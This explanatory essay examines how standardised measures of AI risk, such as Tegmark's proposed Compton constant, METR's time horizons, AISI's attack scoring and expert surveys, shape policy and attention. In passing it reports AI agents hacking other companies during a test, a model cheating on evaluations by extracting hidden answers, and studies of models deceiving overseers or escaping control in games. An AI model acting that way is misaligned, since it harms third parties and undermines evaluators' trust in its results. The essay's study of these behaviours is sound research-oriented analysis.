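# How standardised measurement of AI risk affects policy debate and public attention

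## The claim that a standard measure would change the debate

A standardised measure of AI risk is a number or grade produced by a fixed, published procedure, so that people can compare results across AI systems, dates or testing bodies. Researchers, companies and governments now publish such measures of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they may be. Some of them hope the measures will have political as well as scientific value, by settling arguments that essays, open letters and interviews have left open.

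Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for safe AI development. In May 2025, he proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system, meaning one that surpasses human intelligence in every respect. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He argued that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, their agreement would create the "political will" for international safety rules.

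The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after working out the odds that the explosion would set off a runaway fusion reaction. In a 1959 interview, Compton put those odds at slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three students, gives a bound of 3 in 100,000, about ninety times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. The proposal is therefore modelled on a risk estimate whose size is in doubt.

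Tegmark's 90% comes from a model and depends on the assumptions chosen for it. Engels and colleagues treat the supervision of a strong AI system by a weaker one as a game. They had language models play four such games: finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, judging a debate, spotting a malicious flaw in computer code, and stopping a fictional AI from escaping its company. They used the results to give each model an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point gap means the stronger player is favoured ten to one. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability, allowing a chain of intermediate models to share the work. The success rates were 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for the code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Oversight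 therefore fails about 90% of the time in two of the games but less than half the time in debate, so the estimate depends heavily on which game one thinks resembles real oversight. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that the models deceive because they are prompted to, and they leave an estimate for real systems to future work in more realistic settings.

By then, many researchers supported work on measurement. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Tegmark helped write with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made methods for measuring the impact of AI systems a priority. But no one seems to have adopted the constant itself. No AI company had published one by July 2026, according to the blogger gcoleman86 (2026) in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up*, though this is a weak source for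 a negative claim.

### Three expectations

Tegmark had already tried to persuade AI companies without a standard measure of risk. In March 2023 he organised an open letter asking them to pause developing giant AI systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but The Guardian (2023) reported half a year later that no pause had followed. People who want a future appeal to succeed can draw quite different lessons from this.

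The two sides had no shared fact to argue from. Engels and colleagues cite widely differing views on the probability of losing control of AI. Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton considered it the default outcome, Yann LeCun thinks the probability is negligible, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 20%. An outsider can choose among these views only by deciding whom to trust. With a published procedure, an opponent can rerun the test, reject an assumption, or show that the score changes under other conditions, and both sides can use the results that hold up. Such evidence need not change anyone's mind immediately. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review of research on how American government uses science, observes that once policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence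 or leave it unchallenged. By contrast, Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and a backlash followed.

But a number gives people common ground only if they accept the question it answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises talk of superintelligence as technological determinism, a speculative assumption that technology must progress towards such a system. Someone who agrees with that criticism will not be persuaded by an estimate of the probability of losing control of the system, whether it is 90% or 9%. Measures of what present systems do are more likely to provide common ground, since sceptics need to accept much less to take them seriously.

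A second lesson is that arguments, stories and incidents move policy, and measures only follow. The best reason to expect this comes from Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how American officials use research. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she doubted that policymakers would be receptive to findings until people agreed that a condition was a pressing problem and it had become a live political issue. On that view, policymakers would ignore a measure that arrived earlier. Tegmark's own practice fits this rather well. When experimental OpenAI agents hacked into other companies in July 2026, he went on the news programme Democracy Now! and called the episode a "canary in the coal mine". Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* begins its case for regulation with that incident.

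Tegmark's own explanation of why companies have not paused also poses a harder problem for his claim. He told The Guardian in 2023 that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from pausing. In a later interview, relayed in the Greek outlet Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* ("Artificial intelligence is already out of control"), he describes company heads who know the dangers, distrust one another and cannot stop. If that is right, the companies lack a way to bind their rivals, not a shared estimate of the risk. A Compton constant could then help only by persuading outsiders, presumably governments, to impose the rules that the companies cannot agree on among themselves.

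The remaining expectation is that measures can mislead people, reassure them wrongly, or give them a reason to wait. Compton used his number to approve a test. A company that calculated a low constant for its own system could do the same, and unless somebody else fixed the procedure, the company would choose the games used in the calculation. High numbers can also mislead, because people repeat them without the assumptions behind them. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeated the 90% figure without mentioning Elo ratings or party games, and joked that we would at least know the exact percentage chance of superintelligence ending us all. Weiss noted that government agencies sometimes use research to deflect criticism, regardless of its findings. A call for evidence-based AI policy may similarly be an attempt to postpone rules, or it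 may be a request for better ones.

These expectations can all be correct in different settings. Two engineers might accept a test result as a shared fact, a parliament might ignore it until there is an accident, and a minister might misread it and feel reassured. The important question is which effect is most common, and under what conditions.

### Risk, capability and measure

Much of the confusion about AI numbers comes from conflating capability with risk. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, while risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model writes working attack code in 80 out of 100 attempts, that success rate measures its capability. The risk that it helps to black out a city also depends on who can use the model, what they want, which safeguards stand in their way and how well the power company defends itself. METR, a non-profit that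 tests AI models, publishes a measure of capability called the "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model can complete. Estimating risk from it requires further assumptions, and two people who accept the same time horizon can disagree about all of them.

The Compton constant is closer to a risk, but it is only a probability, and a probability needs a specified event and period. The event matters because losing control of an AI system is different from human extinction. Hinton, whom Engels and colleagues count among those who see loss of control as the default, has also put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These views are consistent, but a reader who saw only two figures labelled "risk" would not realise that.

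The period matters because people may run the same risk repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculate that if each new attempt to oversee a stronger system fails with probability p, and attempts come at regular intervals τ, the chance of still being in control after a time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With one attempt a year and a 10% chance of failure each time, that chance falls to 50% after about six and a half years. With a 90% chance of failure, it falls to 50% in under four months. Regulators of older technologies include the period in their limits. The same paper cites American limits of one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage.

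An argument can include a percentage without using a standardised measure. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) by asking the reader to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the whole family. The 1% is a premise of the story, not a measurement. This is informal argument, which persuades by reasoning, analogy, story or personal authority without a fixed procedure of measurement. Other examples are the comparison with an approaching asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) and the personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", that AI experts give in interviews. Such arguments are not bad for being informal, since some questions about AI have no measurable answer yet, and the question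 of how much danger is acceptable never will. The Compton constant is still a design for a standardised measure, because two companies would have to agree on the same games and the same gap in ability before anyone could compare their figures.

### How people in government use a measure

Even a sound measure can enter a decision in several ways. The standard vocabulary for them owes most to Weiss. Evidence has an instrumental use when it changes a particular decision. It has a conceptual use when it changes how people understand a problem without deciding a case. In symbolic use, people cite evidence to support or delay a decision that they already prefer on other grounds. (The National Research Council credits Weiss with a slightly different list, in which "tactical" use covers most of what is here called symbolic, and notes that other scholars added the symbolic category.)

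In AI policy, a company makes instrumental use of an evaluation, a structured test of a model, if it postpones a release because the result passed a danger level in its own rules. A minister makes conceptual use of test scores if watching them rise for two years leads her to stop thinking of AI as a matter for the next decade, even if she has not proposed a law. A government makes symbolic use of a risk index if it commissions the index mainly to tell critics that it is studying the matter.

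Instrumental use is rare. Weiss thought it took an extraordinary coincidence of circumstances: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and findings that are clear, well supported, on time and not in conflict with strong political interests. A Compton constant would meet few of these conditions today. Experts have no agreed method for calculating it, and the companies that would do so are among those with interests at stake. The National Research Council cites an estimate that programmes backed by evidence accounted for less than 0.2% of American non-military discretionary spending in 2011. Its clearest example of direct use is the census, where a law sets in advance how the results determine each state's number of seats in Congress.

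Conceptual use is far more common. Weiss concluded in 1977 that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to problems. Conaway recommends this finding to educators who expect reports to produce decisions. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence* describes the same pattern in a study that followed federal policymakers over time. This is fairly good news for AI measures, since a slow change in what officials take for granted may eventually matter more than one vote. But Weiss also warned that ideas that reach officials this way are often oversimplified or wrong, and she coined the word "endarkenment" for the result.

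### Why influence is hard to see

If the preamble to an AI law cites a test score, the score may have changed votes, or the sponsors may have settled on the law after an accident and then looked for a number to support it. The preamble would read the same either way. *Climbing the Ladder*, a study of how research comes to be used, ties instrumental use to decisions that users would not otherwise have made. This is the right definition, but it is hard to apply because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

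Asking the people involved is of limited help. The National Research Council points out that researchers have no access to officials' thinking, and that officials probably cannot separate the ways in which they use knowledge. In the autumn of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton in calling for action on AI. His statement, as Common Dreams reports it, doesn't show whether Hinton's warning had changed his mind or whether he already held his view and wanted a Nobel laureate's support.

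Counting citations can also understate a measure's influence, because a measure that nobody cites may have shaped which options seemed reasonable long before the debate began. It is also hard to separate the effects of events that happen together. In July 2026, news of the OpenAI agents' hacking, meetings between the company's chief executive and lawmakers, and a letter from more than 1,100 scientists and AI company employees all reached Washington at about the same time. The hacking happened during what OpenAI intended as a controlled test, so it is hard even to classify it as a measurement or an incident. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review on judging advocacy work describes "foggy chains of causality" in politics and concludes that evaluating any single project is almost impossible. Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by giving a figure to some people at random,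 withholding it from others and comparing the two groups, but they cannot rerun a year of national politics without the figure.

### Four outcomes

"Changing the debate" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Attention is how much people notice a subject, as shown by headlines, searches or parliamentary questions. Belief is what they think is true, such as how likely a disaster is. Policy preference is what they want done about the subject. Adopted policy is what a government or company has committed to do.

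The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development drew a great deal of attention, but no pause followed. Some company heads think AI is dangerous and build it anyway. Concern about AI leads to support for restrictions less reliably than campaigners tend to assume, because a person who becomes convinced that AI is enormously powerful may want his own country to develop it first. According to Democracy Now!, when President Trump was asked about the July hacking and the calls for regulation, he said that his government was looking at controls, that AI was "bigger than anything ever was", and that he did not want to restrict the companies while America was ahead of China. A researcher who finds that readers of a statistic grow more worried would therefore need separate evidence of what those readers want from government.

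A policy, once adopted, can last for a long time despite measurements that cast doubt on it. In the American drug-prevention programme DARE, police officers teach schoolchildren to stay away from drugs. Petrosino, Birkeland and colleagues note in *US state government and DARE* that the programme remained widely popular in local communities even though evaluations consistently cast doubt on whether it had any lasting effect on drug use.

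## How AI risk is turned into a number

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR has published enough about how it constructs the measure for an outsider to recalculate it.

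### Building a time horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks. Its original suite had 170, which Nathan Witkin breaks down by origin in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in the online publication Transformer. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Gary Marcus describes one of the long tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The program has to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and human experts needed nearly 24 hours on average.

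METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful participants' times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times its own testers took.

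METR gives the model six independent runs at each task, inside software that lets it use tools. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the success rates, which predicts the model's chance of success on a task from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

### One curve, two headlines

In December 2025, METR published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two points are enough to reconstruct the whole curve, because a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale has only two parameters. If h is the 50% horizon, t the length of a task and k the steepness of the curve, then

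odds of success = (h / t)^k

When t equals h, the odds are even. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (289 / 27)^k = 4. This gives k = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds by 2^0.585, or about 1.5. For an 8-hour (480-minute) task, the odds are (289 / 480)^0.585, or about 0.74 to 1, and the predicted chance of success is 43%.

| Length of task for a skilled human | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
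|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

A newspaper could accurately report either that the model handles tasks of nearly five hours or that it becomes unreliable after half an hour. Both figures come from the same curve of success rate against task length, which slopes so gently that a small change in the required success rate greatly changes the number of hours.

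Which success rate matters depends on the use. An employer who cannot easily check the work may need a rate of 98% or more. Someone worried about cyberattacks has reason to look at much lower rates, since an attacker can often try again. An attacker who can fail without consequence and makes five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The 80% horizon is therefore a cautious measure of a model's usefulness, but it would understate the danger of some kinds of misuse.

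The curve is also least reliable at its far ends. One of the paper's main authors explains in a note for METR that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates, because two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and so lower the model's 80% horizon. He estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

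METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for Opus 4.5 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Across that interval, with the slope held fixed, the predicted success rate on an 8-hour task ranges from about 30% to 63%. A predicted rate of 43% also does not mean that the model has a near-even chance on every such task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

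### Longer tasks, weaker measurements

A new set of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon without any change in the model. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Most of the new horizons lay within the old error bars, so the revision was largely consistent with the earlier estimates. But anyone who quotes a doubling time needs to say which task suite and which years it covers.

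The larger suite soon became too easy as well. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) the suite was nearly saturated. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR that month estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He points out that nobody could tell from this whether progress had accelerated or the estimate was a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, was still below that limit.

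A month later, METR (2026) had a different difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures robust, so it relied on other test scores and the long-run trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

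The standard rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring capability, but it can mislead anyone who reads the time horizon as a level of danger. A model that cheats more gets a lower score, even though METR lists cheating among the tendencies that worry it.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presented new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse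 than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make a single time horizon harder to defend as a summary of what AI can do.

### Whose hours?

Witkin thinks the graph can't be fixed. He argues, among other things, that its tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them automatically, nobody else is involved, and single mistakes rarely matter. METR acknowledged these differences in its original paper and scored its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, none of the models it tested at the time succeeded more than 30% of the time.

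Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human timings. For the HCAST tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, and Witkin argues that most would have earned more by going slowly. The most telling evidence he cites is METR's own finding that its engineers, who knew the code, were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors on the same problems from METR's codebase. A task that took the contractors five hours might then take an hour or less for someone who does that work as their job.

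METR agrees that its human task times are probably too long for an experienced employee, and says the horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do. Its main defence is that the trend matters more than the level. The algebra supports this if the error is constant. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. A forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon would be too early by log2(10), or about 3.3 doublings, which is just under two years at seven months per doubling.

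Witkin replies that the error need not be constant, since knowing a codebase may save little time on a ten-second task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. He is right, but the effect on the long-run trend is limited. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If the overstatement grew steadily from fivefold for the shortest tasks to eighteenfold for the longest, it would remove about 1.9 of those doublings. Growth would still be exponential, with a doubling time of about 228 days instead of 196.

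The recent acceleration is more vulnerable to errors in estimated human times because it depends on the longest tasks, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite. The METR note reports a colleague's warning that such errors could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. METR's published intervals do not account for these errors because, as Witkin observes, METR calculates them by resampling the tasks after fixing the human times.

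Equal steps on the graph may also not represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies in the flat stretch, where a slight change in its success rate would move the horizon a long way.

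Horizons also differ by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizon for using a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. One reader who replied to Witkin argued that the graph clearly contains some information, so the useful question is how much it should change people's views. That seems the better approach, since there is good evidence of fast growth on well-defined software tasks but only poor evidence for any particular model's horizon.

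### Tests and ordinary work

Data from inside AI companies now allow a partial check of METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two October figures at the midpoints of their bands, crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February.

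In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the length of real work tasks that AI can complete with 80% success against estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. He puts the length for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

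But an hour probably represents different amounts of work in the two datasets, because OpenAI's researchers know their own code and METR's contractors did not know the code they were given. If familiarity alone makes people 5 to 18 times faster, as it did for METR's engineers, it could explain a large part of the 33-fold gap. The rest would have to come from messier tasks, errors in the extrapolation, or differences in what counts as success. OpenAI's own figures vary widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam's data are therefore a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of office work, but a weaker reason to think that capability has stalled, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

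### An attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has built a measure closer to a specific harm. A model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network, and its score is the number of runs in which it completes every step. The score doesn't depend on timing humans, so it avoids much of what Witkin objects to. A completed run is also easy for a minister to understand.

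A score that counts only completed runs responds very unevenly to progress. Suppose, for simplicity, that an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of success at each one. At 90% per step, the model would finish only 3% of its runs (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 95% it would finish 19%, and at 99% it would finish 72%. Judged by this score, a model that has been improving steadily for a year will seem useless and then suddenly dangerous. The average number of steps completed would show the improvement earlier, but it is harder to interpret because a half-finished attack may do no damage.

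This is still a measure of capability, and the risk depends partly on how closely real targets resemble the simulated one. A company whose staff notice an intruder and disconnect machines is harder to attack than a network nobody is watching. The simulation may be a fairly close match for a small firm with no security staff.

### From a failure rate to a risk

Most safety tests are much simpler than AISI's. They put a fixed list of dangerous or offensive requests to a model and report how often it responds badly. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and compared them with how engineers calculate risk, by multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, so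 on most of the benchmarks an insult and a recipe for poison can each count as one failure. Of those 36, just 14 gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

Benchmark scores also leave out likelihood, because a test's list of requests is not a sample of what users ask. Suppose two chatbots have the same benchmark score, each responding badly to 2% of harmful requests, and each receives 10 million messages a day. If one message in 10,000 is harmful on the first service and one in 1,000 on the second, they will produce 20 and 200 harmful answers a day. Yu and colleagues, who combine test scores with estimates of real use, also find that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they imply.

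They also classify the benchmarks by what the designers knew to look for. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of anticipated risks, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A good score therefore mostly means that a model has avoided familiar failures. A company that presents it as general evidence of safety is claiming more than the test can support.

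Yu and colleagues think better design can fix much of this, for instance by calibrating failure rates to real use and justifying severity scales. But *AI Benchmarks*, a review of about 100 studies, also cites commercial incentives and the gaming of results as problems, and concludes that benchmarking may be ill-suited to providing the assurances policymakers need. The two views are compatible, because a well-designed benchmark can help a regulator compare two models without showing whether either is safe enough to release.

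### Counting what has gone wrong

An incident count is a yearly total of injuries, frauds and near misses involving AI, compiled from news stories and other reports. In principle, it is closer to risk than any capability score, because it is based on harms that have happened and does not require inferring real-world harm from laboratory results.

A count of AI incidents measures reporting as well as harm. Journalists may cover AI failures more eagerly after a famous one, while victims of a successful fraud may never learn that AI was involved. The count also needs to be compared with how much AI is used. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third, though the headline will be that incidents have doubled. Without weights for severity, the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could count the same as one chatbot's false statement about a politician. The count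 for a catastrophe that has never happened is zero, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

### Asking experts for a probability

For such events, researchers often turn to expert opinion. The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has polled AI researchers three times since 2016. In the third poll, described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, it asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Of about 20,000 researchers invited, 2,778 took part, and half answered 5% or more. Headlines reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, leaving out disempowerment and presenting a median opinion as a finding.

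The critics object to the survey's questions, sample and funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took a doomer's perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the organisers had left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Others pointed to funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly emphasises existential threats from AI.

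Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. Her team had also widened the range of conferences and tried to get more responses. The poll is decent evidence that worry about extinction extends beyond a fringe of the field, though a response rate of about 14% means Mitchell's suspicion could be right. Dietterich's deeper objection is that most respondents probably did no careful analysis of risk. Averaging 2,778 guesses doesn't resolve this, because it only reduces the random differences between them.

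The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. One question asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

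Headlines can easily leave out the condition. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The question is also about when a capability will exist, not what harm would follow. Policymakers can use the answers to judge roughly how long they may have to prepare, but they would need much more information to estimate the danger.

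The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. On METR's chart, most of the growth that the experts expected by December had appeared in under three weeks. The standardised measure was useful here because it tested the experts' informal judgments quickly and publicly.

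Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested against a record of outcomes, a point central to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper considers three ways of justifying a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI extinctions. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical theory and observation, but nobody has such a theory of AI catastrophe. That leaves subjective judgment, and a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is little guide to her skill at predicting very rare events. Telling whether a forecaster who says 5% is better calibrated than one who says 1% would take many similar cases, perhaps a hundred, in which the first forecast implies about five disasters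 and the second about one.

Governments have to judge the risk even when the estimates are unreliable, because a decision to do nothing also rests on some view of it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible. This approach is sensible for cheap measures, such as better security at AI companies. It helps much less with a proposal to halt development, which would be so costly that the case for it depends heavily on how likely people think catastrophe is.

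## How a published measure reaches the press and the public

Reporters and officials can follow only a few problems at a time, so most published numbers never reach anyone outside the field that produced them. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and concluded that they learned of problems in three main ways. Indicators are figures collected regularly, such as road deaths or the cost of hospital care. Focusing events are sudden, visible harms or near misses, such as a plane crash. Feedback is news of how existing programmes are working, for instance from audits or constituents' complaints.

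Kingdon found that officials watch indicators mainly for change, and that countable problems have an advantage over others. But a figure becomes a political problem only when people decide that the government should do something about it, and that often takes a crisis. Focusing events such as disasters tend to fade from attention unless they confirm something people already suspected, and an indicator can raise that suspicion in advance.

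For *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones counted decades of press articles and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. A subject could go almost unnoticed for years while a small circle of specialists managed it, then attract a rush of coverage and new participants when its public image changed. In later work, they argued that governments generally underreact to a signal while it builds and overreact once they notice it.

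Kingdon's account implies that a slowly rising indicator should attract modest attention when it changes noticeably, and much more when an event makes people see what the figures mean. Baumgartner and Jones's account implies that it should attract almost no attention for years and then, suddenly, more than the latest data point would justify. An exponential trend is especially easy to miss early on. When the time horizon of the best AI models doubled from two seconds to four, people outside the field had little reason to care, although the proportional change was as large as a rise from two hours to four.

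Counts of headlines or internet searches could test these predictions for AI. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the attention drawn by measures, open letters and incidents, so the best available evidence is the history of one unusually famous measure.

### The METR graph goes public

METR published its time-horizon graph on 19 March 2025. The graph covered six years of models, so its first readers saw the whole rise at once. It was also easy to pass on because everyone knows what an hour of work is. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of around three hours, which made the later model's tasks 5,400 times "harder". That comparison is easy to repeat, although Fithian's reanalysis suggests that difficulty doesn't rise so neatly with time.

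The graph also stayed in the news. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after publication. They would have grown about 2.4-fold at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. Each new model therefore tended to be above the original trend line, which gave people a reason to post the graph again.

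Social media users soon applied METR's graph to work of every kind. Marcus complained that none of the posts he had seen considered that a trend in software tasks might not hold for other kinds of thinking. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to people reading the graph as a forecast of AGI by 2030. METR had extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one month between late 2028 and early 2031, whereas the post held that AGI should be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Forecasters also took up the graph. Witkin reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. He also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

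The general press covered the graph later and all at once. By the middle of March 2026, MIT Technology Review had called it the most misunderstood graph in AI, and the journalist Derek Thompson had written about it at length. In April, Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots devoted an episode to it, and The New York Times sent a columnist to METR's office. A year of mostly specialist interest followed by a burst of coverage is roughly what Baumgartner and Jones would predict. The most likely trigger was Anthropic's November 2025 update to Claude Code, a tool that writes software with little supervision. Programmers began to report that it did hours of their work in minutes, and readers could now connect the curve to something they or their colleagues had used. This resembles Kingdon's pairing of an indicator with an event, except that the event was a commercial success rather than a disaster.

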